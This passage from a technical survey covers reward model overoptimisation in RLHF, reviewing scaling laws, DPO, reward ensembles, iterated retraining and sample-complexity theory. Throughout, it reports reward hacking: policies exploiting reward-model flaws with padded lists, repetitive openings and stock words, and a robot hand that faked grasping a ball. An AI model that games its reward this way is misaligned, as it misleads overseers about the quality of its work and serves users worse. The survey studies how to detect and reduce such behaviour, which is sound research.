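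Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found no clear sign that the larger one was better at exploiting flaws in the reward model. It started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is reassuring, but the evidence comes from only two policies, both very small by today's standards. The researchers also warned that their curves might not hold for models capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

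In these experiments, using the usual KL penalty had the same effect as training without one and stopping earlier. Training settled at a lower KL divergence, but the gold reward at any given divergence was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

### Why the gold reward falls

Random error in the reward model isn't enough to explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Then, on average, half of any increase in the proxy score is an increase in the gold score, and the rest is noise. The policy improves less than the proxy score suggests, but it still improves. For the gold reward to fall, the errors must get worse as the policy moves away from the responses in the comparisons.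 For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than anyone wants. Gao and colleagues think this kind of error is mostly responsible for the β term.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show how quickly such errors can grow. In theory, the best policy for a reward r and a KL penalty of weight λ takes each response's original probability, multiplies it by a factor of

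$$e^{r/\lambda}$$

and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the reward model overrates one response by 1 point, that response gets e^(1/λ) times the weight it should have relative to the others. That is 2.7 times too much when λ is 1, but 148 times too much when λ is 0.2. Relaxing the penalty therefore increases the effect of an error exponentially.

They also calculated the highest reward that any method could achieve at each KL divergence, and compared it with real results on summarisation and on safe answers to harmful prompts. Best-of-n came close to the limit throughout, while reinforcement learning fell well short. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence for the same gain. But at the highest KL divergences, best-of-n needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt, which is far too much computation for a deployed system. The test also used the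 same reward model for optimisation and scoring, so it doesn't show which method is safer when the reward is wrong. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores rather than equal KL divergence, the results were much more similar, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak in gold reward.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It scores each response by the change in its log-probability, multiplied by a constant, and fits these scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. One might hope that DPO avoids overoptimisation, since the policy has no separate reward model to exploit.

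In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They varied how far each policy could move from its starting point, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred its summaries to ones written by people. As KL divergence from the starting point increased, this win rate rose and then fell. The policies allowed to move furthest often did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse.

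The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the results support the general shape of the curve more than the exact formula.

Larger models overoptimised less here, and with IPO the 6.9-billion-parameter model hardly overoptimised at all. This is compatible with the earlier result that the size of the policy made little difference, because in DPO one network is both the policy and the reward model. Enlarging the policy therefore also enlarges the reward model, and larger reward models were already known to be harder to overoptimise.

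Rafailov and colleagues give a simple example of how this kind of training can go wrong. Suppose one person prefers response A to B and another prefers B to A. The loss is lowest when A and B have equal scores. A policy can achieve this by giving each of them half the probability, but also by giving both almost none and giving nearly all of it to a response C that nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny part of the possible responses, so many such solutions are possible. The usual training statistics do not help detect them, because the accuracy of a DPO policy's implied scores in matching the preference labels had little or no relationship with the quality of its summaries.

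### Averaging several reward models

In McKinney and colleagues' two-room experiment, an ensemble averaged out most of the accidental high scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ensembles of five reward models would also help with language models, using a simulated judge of 7 billion parameters. Human annotators often disagree, so the researchers also ran the experiments with a random 25% of the labels reversed.

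The experiments compared three ways of combining scores from several reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n, using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty eliminated overoptimisation up to 12,500 samples. Final gold rewards were about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the average still led to overoptimisation.

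In reinforcement learning, these two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it completely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably. The ensembles also added to the gains from larger reward models and more data. All five members learned from the same labels, so the improvement required no extra human work.

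Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion, mostly using comparisons made by people. They trained reward models that were almost equally accurate on new comparisons like those in the training data. Yet two reward models built on separately pretrained language models picked different winners from 16 responses more than half the time. Ensembles of separately pretrained models did better than ensembles whose members shared their pretraining. On summarisation, their best-of-n choices beat the starting policy's output 90% of the time, compared with 87% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85% for single reward models. The better ensembles are much more expensive because they require pretraining several language models from scratch.

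Even the members of these ensembles had errors in common. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. Training for factual accuracy instead produced short summaries that left out numbers, presumably because a summary that states little contains few mistakes. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these patterns, so combining their scores did not help.

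Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove why this happens. As an ensemble grows, its policy approaches the one that the average of all possible members would produce, and the difference shrinks with the square root of the ensemble's size. The policy therefore approaches the best one possible if that average is right, but adding members that share a bias only reproduces the bias more reliably.

The computation needed to run several reward models is easier to reduce. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimization* (2024) describes a single 1.3-billion-parameter network with three output layers, which reached about the same gold reward as three full reward models. But sharing almost the whole network seems unlikely to make the members' errors more varied.

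### Retraining the reward model

Another remedy is periodic RLHF, with fresh comparisons and a new reward model in each round. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose k rounds of training each cover a distance of d/k, and each round has a new reward model with the same α and β. Adding up the gains gives

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

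The last term is the benefit of retraining. It grows with the logarithm of k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.1, four rounds would raise the gain at 55 nats from 0.74 to 1.76. But to keep α and β constant, every round's reward model has to be as good as the first, which would probably require as many new labels each time. Retraining also doesn't reduce the errors already included in α, such as random noise.

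Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a simulated judge, a 410-million-parameter policy and new comparisons for 1,000 prompts per round. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and fell below that of the starting policy. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained with every method they tried.

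The best approach was to train each reward model on all the comparisons so far and to restart the policy from its original state in every round. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation. Restarting wastes the computation used to train earlier policies. It also breaks the formula's assumption that distances add up across rounds, so the experiment does not test the formula directly.

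Part of the improvement probably came from more data, since the final reward model had four times as many comparisons as the first. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than in the first round. Labels on current behaviour are therefore more valuable than the same number of older labels, as the 2017 Pong experiment also suggested.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, consider that full retraining at every step takes too much computation. They update only a small part of the reward model and give it access to the policy's internal activations. This raised win rates on a chat benchmark by 5.2% to 8.0% with little extra computation. However, the updates use no new labels. The reward model learns from pairs of the responses it scored highest and lowest, so it can adapt to the policy's changing behaviour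 but gets no new information about what people want.

### What a simulated judge leaves out

Experiments with a simulated judge show that overoptimisation can happen even when every label is consistent and correct by definition. Learning from a limited number of comparisons is enough to cause it. Real judges add problems that these experiments cannot measure.

The most important problem the simulated experiments leave out is that people can prefer the wrong response. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without grasping it. In a simulated experiment, whatever the gold model scores highly counts as good, so a policy that exploits the gold model's errors would appear to have succeeded. Randomly reversing a quarter of the labels does not reproduce this problem, because random mistakes tend to cancel out with enough data.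 If people consistently fall for the same trick, more data will train the reward model to reward it.

The gold model is also a neural network, and its flaws may resemble the proxy's. Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence of this when they evaluated their policies with both a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the proxy and a general language model not trained on them. The general model detected more reward hacking. Experiments in which the gold model and the proxy are similar may therefore underestimate the damage or detect it too late.

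Experiments with a simulated judge can show how many labels a method needs, but not whether people could supply that many for long or difficult tasks, or what those labels would cost.

### A current model trained on human preferences

Most of these experiments used models that are now small and old. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues tested a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on two tasks where good work is hard to define: replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. The reward model for counselling was based on clinical psychologists' annotations, and the one for stories was based on readers' preferences. They trained the policy for 200 steps of 512 responses each and used a separate benchmark for each task to estimate the true quality.

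Both learned rewards kept rising, while the benchmark scores rose and then fell. The counselling score dropped from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37, and the story score from 58.9 to 54.8.

The reason was that the responses had become repetitive. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. Many replies also packed several questions into one, or ended by offering the patient two options. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. None of these habits is a serious fault in a single response, and the reward model scored only one response at a time. On the counselling benchmark, the rating for natural, unrepetitive language fell the most, from 3.29 to 2.52.

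The policy's private reasoning also changed, even though the reward model did not score it. The prompts in the story task came from an online forum, and the share of reasoning texts that named the forum rose from 1% to 59%.

Baldo and colleagues tried to stop such habits during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty each time, described in words. A smaller language model then checks every new response against the current list, and each match takes 0.5 off the reward:

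$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x, y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties triggered})$$

Penalties that no longer match any response drop off the list. In the counselling run, the system found 20 patterns in total.

| Training reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

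The penalties raised the peak on both tasks and made the later decline much smaller. They can only take effect after a habit has appeared in the responses, and checking every response takes extra compute. They need no further human labels, but they rely partly on a language model to judge what counts as a good response.

Longer conversations did not solve the problem. Baldo and colleagues had the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient and included its earlier replies in the reward model's input, so that the reward model might give repetition a lower score. The benchmark score still rose and then fell, and the policy developed some of the same behaviours.

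They also tried to repair the counselling reward model itself. Using responses from the earlier training, they built about 15,000 new comparisons in which a high-scoring response that triggered no penalties beat one that triggered a penalty. They added these to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model. A policy trained on it exploited mostly different flaws, and its benchmark score again rose and then fell. The old and new reward models were 78.5% and 78.6% accurate on test comparisons, so this accuracy, the usual check, would not have revealed how easy either was to exploit.

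This seems to conflict with Wolf and colleagues' finding that retraining helps, but the procedures were quite different. Wolf and colleagues collected new judgements on the policy's latest behaviour in every round. Baldo and colleagues retrained once, and their new comparisons came from the penalty list and the old reward model's scores instead of from psychologists. Their result shows that correcting a list of known flaws is not enough, but it leaves open how well repeated rounds of expert judgement would work on a model of this size. Each round would also take more of the psychologists' time.

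## Theory of how many comparisons are needed and what they can buy

Experiments can test only a few dataset sizes, while mathematical results cover every size but only for idealised judges and rewards. Some of the mathematical results concern how many comparisons it takes to learn a usable reward, and others concern the most a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons.

### Estimating the reward

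Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed a simple case. They describe each response to a prompt by d fixed numerical features and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of these, so only the d weights have to be learned. This resembles a reward model made by training only the last layer of a language model. In the survey by Liu, Shi and Sun, d is 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B. If people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, finding the weights is a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

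Under mild conditions, the error after n comparisons is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

$$\|\hat{\theta} - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The left-hand side measures how far the estimated weights are from the true ones, as the root-mean-square error in predicted score differences over the pairs in the dataset. C is a constant, and γ depends on how widely the rewards vary.

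Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features takes about twice as many. By this formula, LLaMA 70B would need only about twice as many comparisons as LLaMA 7B, despite having ten times as many parameters. This is encouraging for large reward models, but developers usually train the whole network, which changes the features, so the theorem no longer applies exactly.

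### Small errors and bad policies

The formula averages error over the pairs in the dataset, so it can hide a large error on a response that rarely appears there. Suppose people have compared responses A and B thousands of times, and response C only once, with A. C is worse than A by one point, but a Bradley-Terry judge would still choose it 27% of the time. If the judge chooses C in that one comparison, the best fit to the data gives C the highest score allowed, and a policy that always picks the top-scoring response will pick C. More comparisons between A and B won't correct C's score, and the average error stays tiny because C appears in only one pair.

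Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can persist at any dataset size. In their example with four possible actions, a policy based on the plain estimate falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons people make. The result requires the poorly measured action to stay rare or absent as the dataset grows, which is realistic for text because datasets cover so few of the possible responses.

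Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) studied the problem more generally in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* and proved that low error in a learned reward does not guarantee a good policy. The bound in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) combines the reward model's error on its own training distribution with an amplification factor, which grows as the policy moves towards responses that were rare in that distribution. For example, a reward model might correctly score 999 responses in 1,000 and overrate the last one by 10 points. Its average error is 0.01 points, but the error is 10 points for a policy that produces only the overrated response.

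Policy training searches for such responses, and with a KL penalty their weight grows exponentially with their scores. According to *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026), this is why average prediction error does not match the purpose of a reward model. It also helps explain why Tien and colleagues' accurate reward models produced such poor policies.

### Pessimism and coverage

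Zhu and colleagues show that a more cautious method succeeds on the same four-action problem. It keeps every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the comparisons, values each policy at the lowest reward that any of those sets gives it, and picks the policy with the highest value. If A's estimated reward is 2 ± 0.1 and C's is 3 ± 4, the method values A at 1.9 and C at −1, so it picks A.

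This pessimistic policy gets steadily closer to the best one as comparisons accumulate, as long as the dataset covers the best policy's behaviour. It doesn't have to cover everything else, since bad responses that nobody has judged simply get low values. If Λ measures how poorly the dataset covers the best policy, the shortfall is at most proportional to

$$\Lambda\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor across all problems of this kind. When Λ doubles, the same guarantee takes four times as many comparisons, so learning about the right behaviour can take a very large number of comparisons if the labels are on the wrong behaviour.

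In a simulation of the four-action problem, Zhu and colleagues used 10 to 500 comparisons and repeated each run 100 times. The error in the estimated reward fell as expected. The policy based on the plain estimate remained poor, while the pessimistic one improved.

This method may not be directly usable for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues regard the usual KL penalty as a rough substitute. Taking the lowest score in an ensemble, as Coste and colleagues did, is closer to the theorem's idea. Neither can help a policy find good behaviour that is missing from the comparisons.

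People can also rank several responses at once. The developers of InstructGPT split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine responses became 36 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that splitting rankings this way works, although fitting the whole ranking together makes better use of large datasets.

### When comparisons are no harder than rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that, for many problems, a policy needs no more practice to learn from comparisons than from numerical rewards, even though a comparison contains less information.

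The method puts an interface between the human judges and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit the judges' answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward for some behaviour, the interface checks whether these candidates give roughly the same value. If so, it returns a reward without asking anyone. Otherwise, people repeatedly compare the behaviour with one fixed reference behaviour. The interface converts how often they prefer the behaviour into a reward and discards the candidates that don't fit.

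The algorithm then needs exactly as many interactions with its environment as its guarantee requires with the true reward, provided that it can tolerate small errors in the reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of comparisons is at most

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}$$

Here d measures the complexity of the possible reward functions, g is the error the algorithm can tolerate, and α is the lowest slope of the curve relating score differences to choice probabilities. The formula does not include the length of training. If the reward is simple, a harder environment or a longer training run need not require more labels, which supports the original claim that the method can be economical with them.

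The bound is much worse if the reward is complicated. Suppose a task has 100 combinations of situation and action, each with its own unrelated reward, and each episode lasts 10 steps. The formulas then give 100,000/ε² episodes of practice and 1,000,000/(α²ε²) comparisons to get within ε of the best policy. The human judges would have to give more answers than the policy plays episodes. Wang and colleagues show that more specialised algorithms can reduce the number of comparisons, but any large reduction requires a reward with enough structure that one answer informs many others.

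The theorem also requires human choices to be noisy in a known way. If the judge always picked the better behaviour, the problem would sometimes be impossible to solve. Suppose a bad outcome is worth 0 and a good one 3, and a policy must choose between a guaranteed middling outcome and an even gamble on the other two. The gamble is worth 1.5 on average, so it is the right choice if the middling outcome is worth 1 and the wrong choice if it is worth 2, but a perfect judge would rank the three outcomes identically in both cases. A Bradley-Terry judge would prefer the middling outcome to the bad one 73% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so enough answers would reveal the difference. Ibarz and colleagues encountered the same problem in Seaquest.

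No reward function can represent circular preferences, such as preferring rock to scissors, scissors to paper and paper to rock. For these, Wang and colleagues instead look for a von Neumann winner, a policy that people prefer to any other policy at least half the time. In this example, the winner chooses each option a third of the time. Finding a von Neumann winner amounts to solving a two-player game, which existing reinforcement learning methods can often do.

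### Why lopsided comparisons teach so little

The constants γ and α both come from the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at the edge of the range of scores. The slope is 0.25 where two responses score equally, 0.045 where they differ by 3, and 0.0025 where they differ by 6. The number of comparisons in the bounds grows with the inverse square of the slope, so increasing the difference from 3 to 6 multiplies the number of comparisons by more than 300. When people compare whole episodes, the range of total scores can grow with every step, in which case the bounds grow exponentially with episode length.

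*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is a real difficulty as well as a weakness in the proofs. Suppose two responses score 5 and 7, and people compare each with a poor response that scores 0. The first wins 99.3% of the time and the second 99.9%. Telling those rates apart takes roughly 900 comparisons for each response. If people compare the two good responses directly, the better one wins 88% of the time, and about seven comparisons are enough. If both good responses scored 5 points higher, the indirect method would need about 150 times as many comparisons, while the direct method would still need about seven.

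The best opponent is therefore another good response, but a developer doesn't have one at the start. Chen and colleagues solve this by training in stages. In each stage, people compare the current policy's responses with those of a fixed opponent, and the resulting policy becomes the opponent in the next stage. Even a weak opponent is enough for the policy to improve by a constant amount per stage, so the number of stages only has to grow in proportion to R, the range of the rewards.

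The resulting bound on the number of comparisons is proportional to R⁷, whereas all earlier bounds for online RLHF grew exponentially in R. This settles a theoretical question, because earlier researchers had suspected exponential growth might be unavoidable. But R⁷ is still enormous, and if other factors were equal and an earlier bound grew as e^R, the new bound would be smaller only for R above about 21. With a score difference that large, a Bradley-Terry judge would choose the worse response less than once in a billion comparisons.

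Chen and colleagues' experiments showed modest practical gains. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with a reward model as the judge. On new prompts of the same kind, their method's final win rate was 73.3%, compared with 72.4% for repeated rounds of DPO and 73.0% for an earlier exploration method. A separate test, in which one response in each pair always came from the starting policy, supports their explanation. The trained policy beat the starting policy 89% of the time, but the distribution of its rewards barely changed between the second and third rounds.

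*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that some earlier exploration methods can fail for an exponentially long time. In one example, there are three possible responses, one good and two equally bad, and the method selects responses whose advantage over a reference response is uncertain. If the good response is the reference and nobody happens to judge it early on, the method selects the two bad ones and keeps asking people to compare them with each other, which reveals nothing about how they compare with the good one.

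With a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays far from the best one for about half of e^(r/λ) rounds, where r is the range of rewards and λ is the weight of the KL penalty. If r/λ is 20, that is more than 240 million comparisons. Li and Yan's remedy is to compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. This removes the exponential growth, but learning becomes slower in another way. After T comparisons, the total shortfall grows at most as

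$$T^{(\lambda+1)/(\lambda+2)}$$

Halving the average shortfall therefore takes four times as many comparisons when λ is close to zero and eight times as many when λ is 1. Li and Yan suspect some slowdown of this kind is unavoidable. Their theorem covers a fixed list of responses with no prompts, a much simpler setting than a chat assistant's. Both remedies compare the policy with a recent version of itself, which gives some theoretical support for collecting labels throughout training.

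### A ceiling on what comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found a formula for how the gold reward depends on KL divergence, but no clean rule for how it depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, meaning the furthest the policy may move from its starting point, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

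$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

They derive this from a simple model of choosing among responses. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. People have compared M pairs, chosen without any knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, so it earns the average. The trained policy sees all the comparisons, then picks a relevant response. Its gain over the starting policy, Δ, cannot exceed

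$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof has one part for the KL budget and one for the comparisons.

For the KL budget, start with the rewards that the starting policy earns. Since it chooses blindly, these follow the original normal distribution, in which very high rewards are rare. A policy can earn more only by making the rare high rewards more likely, and this uses up KL divergence. A standard inequality limits how far the average can rise. For any positive number t,

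$$t\Delta \le K + \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t(R-\mu)}\right] \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

where R is the reward of a response chosen by the starting policy and μ is the average reward. Dividing by t gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. This holds for every t, so one can choose the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2K)/σ. The result is Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

The comparisons limit the gain because M pairs contain at most 2M different responses. The policy has learned nothing about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the judged responses are relevant to a given prompt. Even if the policy knew their exact rewards, it could do no better than choose the best of them, or an unjudged response if they were all below average. The expected maximum of N independent draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Extending this bound to allow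 for the varying number of relevant responses gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both limits apply, so the average gain can't exceed the smaller one.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this ceiling. They take √(2M) responses and have people compare every pair once. With a perfect judge, these comparisons give a complete ranking, and the policy picks the best relevant response that its KL budget allows. When M and K are large, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. The gain grows at the same rate with a Bradley-Terry judge, but the guarantee is weaker when the judge is noisier.

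Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 1,000,000 raises the square root of log M by about 22%. The table gives the ceiling for several dataset sizes, assuming that half of all responses are relevant to a prompt and that the KL budget is large enough. The costs assume $1 per comparison, the lower end of Lambert's range for human labels.

| Comparisons | log M | Highest possible gain, in standard deviations | Cost of labels |
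|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 4.3 | $10,000 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 4.8 | $100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 5.3 | $1 million |
| 1,000,000,000 | 20.7 | 6.4 | $1 billion |

Going from a million comparisons to a billion raises the ceiling by 22%, the same as going from 10,000 to a million. If this rule holds, more labels always help, but buying them soon becomes an extremely expensive way to improve a policy. The 22% figure depends on how many judged responses are relevant to each prompt. If only one response in 1,000 were relevant, going from 10,000 to a million comparisons would raise the ceiling by 58%, but from a much lower starting point.

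The formula also suggests how far to optimise. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in proportion to the logarithm of pM. If K is smaller, the policy can't use all the information in the comparisons, and if it is larger, the policy risks overoptimisation. Under this rule, each tenfold increase in comparisons justifies about 2.3 more nats. Developers can't apply these numbers directly to reinforcement learning, which usually uses far more KL divergence for the same gain. With best-of-n sampling, reaching 9.2 nats takes about 27,000 samples per prompt, and reaching 13.8 takes about 2.7 million.

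### Testing the rule with a 70-billion-parameter judge

Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on M using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. A 4-billion-parameter language model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300,000 pairs. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy could achieve on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each.

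They optimised against the proxy using best-of-n and tilting, which reweights the existing responses by an exponential function of their scores and approximates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. For each setting, they fitted a + b·f(M) to the results from ten reward models, with four choices of f. The table gives the share of variation each formula explained for the smallest proxy, with noise-free labels and best-of-n.

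| Assumed growth with M | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M in this range. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker. With the smallest proxy, the two were statistically indistinguishable, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. With the two larger proxies and noise-free labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better. The two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so distinguishing them reliably would take a much wider range. The fits also include a free constant a, so the 22% figure comes from the theorem and is not a measured improvement.

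Noise in the labels did not change the overall pattern. When the researchers drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed about a third of them, the √(log M) formula still explained about 95% or more of the variation.

The experiment tests the growth with M better than it tests the advice on K. The largest best-of-n search reached only 8 nats, while log M reached 12.6. The experiment also did not train policies by reinforcement learning or use human judges.

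### Independent rewards and pairs chosen in advance

The rewards in the theorem follow a normal distribution. When Aouad and colleagues examined the gold scores for four prompts, all four distributions had longer tails of bad responses than of good ones. The rule still fitted well, so exact normality may not matter much. But a distribution with many more exceptional responses could behave differently, because the logarithm in the formula comes from how rare such responses are.

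Independence is a stronger assumption. It means that judging one response reveals nothing about any other, whereas a reward model is meant to apply what it learns from some responses to others it has never seen. A real reward model could therefore exceed the theorem's upper bound. The experiment is more informative here because the proxies had to generalise to new test prompts, and their gains still grew only roughly logarithmically.

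The theorem also assumes that nobody uses earlier answers to decide which pair to compare next. This excludes deliberately choosing informative pairs and collecting fresh labels as the policy improves. If every response is relevant and the judge is perfect, comparing every pair, as in the theorem's construction, takes a million comparisons to rank about 1,400 responses. A knockout tournament, which uses earlier answers to choose later pairs, finds the best of 1,000,001 responses with the same number of comparisons. By the square-root formula, that would raise the gain by about 38%, although the tournament would be much less useful if a later prompt made the winner irrelevant. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work.

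## Experiments with larger reward models, larger policies and longer training

Most of the experiments on overoptimisation used policies with at most a few billion parameters. Since 2024, companies and universities, mainly in China, have published experiments with reward models and policies of up to 200 billion parameters. Some papers report smooth improvement with size, while others conclude that RLHF hardly scales. They disagree partly because they measure different things.

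### Three ways to measure a reward model

Measuring a reward model's accuracy (or loss) on held-out comparisons takes the least compute, because it requires no policy. Researchers can also use best-of-n, where the reward model picks the best of n responses and a separate test scores its picks. They can generate the responses once and reuse them for every reward model. Measuring the quality of a policy trained on the reward takes the most compute, because each reward model needs its own training run, but it is the only one of these measures that directly tests the purpose of RLHF, which is to produce a good policy.

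Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested how well accuracy predicts the other two. On most of their benchmark, a reward model sees four responses to a prompt and must score the only good one highest, so guessing gets 25%. The 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results on seven other tests.

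The link with policy training was much weaker. Malik and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 different reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones, with averages around 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly. The researchers had built these from a model fine-tuned differently from the policy, or had trained them on different kinds of prompts. They therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top-ranked reward model instead of using the model itself.

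This difference makes sense because best-of-16 only chooses among responses sampled from the starting policy, which by the usual formula gives a KL divergence of just 1.8 nats from that policy. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further, so that it produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

Accuracy is even less informative when predicting one particular person's preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best of three benchmarks produced a ranking of reward models that had a correlation of only 0.26 with their best-of-n results and 0.37 with the results of policy training. The correlations for the other two benchmarks were between 0.03 and 0.14.

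### Fifteen million forum votes

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Lin and colleagues (*WorldPM*, 2025) used votes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. This gave them about 15 million comparisons, which would cost at least $15 million at Lambert's prices for human labels. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and measured their loss on 12 test sets of three kinds.

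Three of the sets test whether a reward model can detect flawed answers, such as well-written ones that contain a deliberate error or don't address the question. On these sets, the loss fell as a power law for all three sizes, so each doubling of the data reduced it by about the same percentage.

On six sets of questions with right answers, the results depended on model size. The smallest model did not improve on any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two but got worse on some harder sets, including a set of graduate-level science questions. The largest model improved on all six.

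The remaining three sets contain subjective preferences. Their labels come from visitors to Chatbot Arena (a website where people compare chatbots' answers), from trained annotators, and from GPT-4. More data did not improve models of any size, and the loss sometimes rose. The 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one. This is the most worrying result for RLHF, because developers can often check maths and code without a reward model, but they cannot check in the same way whether an answer suits people's tastes.

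### Does style explain the flat results?

Wang and colleagues suspect that a preference for certain styles hides some of the improvement. Stack Exchange voters tend to favour longer answers, and the reward models at first exaggerated this preference. Early in training, a model was right on 82% of pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Almost all of its later improvement was on the second group. Larger models relied less on length, as did models trained for longer. But on a test set whose judges like long answers with many headings, a reward model that has stopped favouring such answers will appear to have got worse.

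To test this, the researchers predicted each judge's choice from two things at once, the reward model's scores and the style of the answers. The log-odds of choosing the first answer were

$$R = \alpha D + \beta \cdot Z$$

where D is the difference between the two scores, and Z measures the differences in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold passages. They chose α and β to fit the labels as well as possible. If the judges simply like long answers, β accounts for this, and the reward model no longer loses out by ignoring length.

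With this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model generally beat the 7-billion-parameter one, although it remained slightly behind on GPT-4's labels. But more training data still brought no improvement. The correction hardly changed the results on the trained annotators' labels, so a preference for style cannot explain why the loss on those labels stayed flat. Wang and colleagues think forum votes may conflict with chat preferences in other ways they did not measure.

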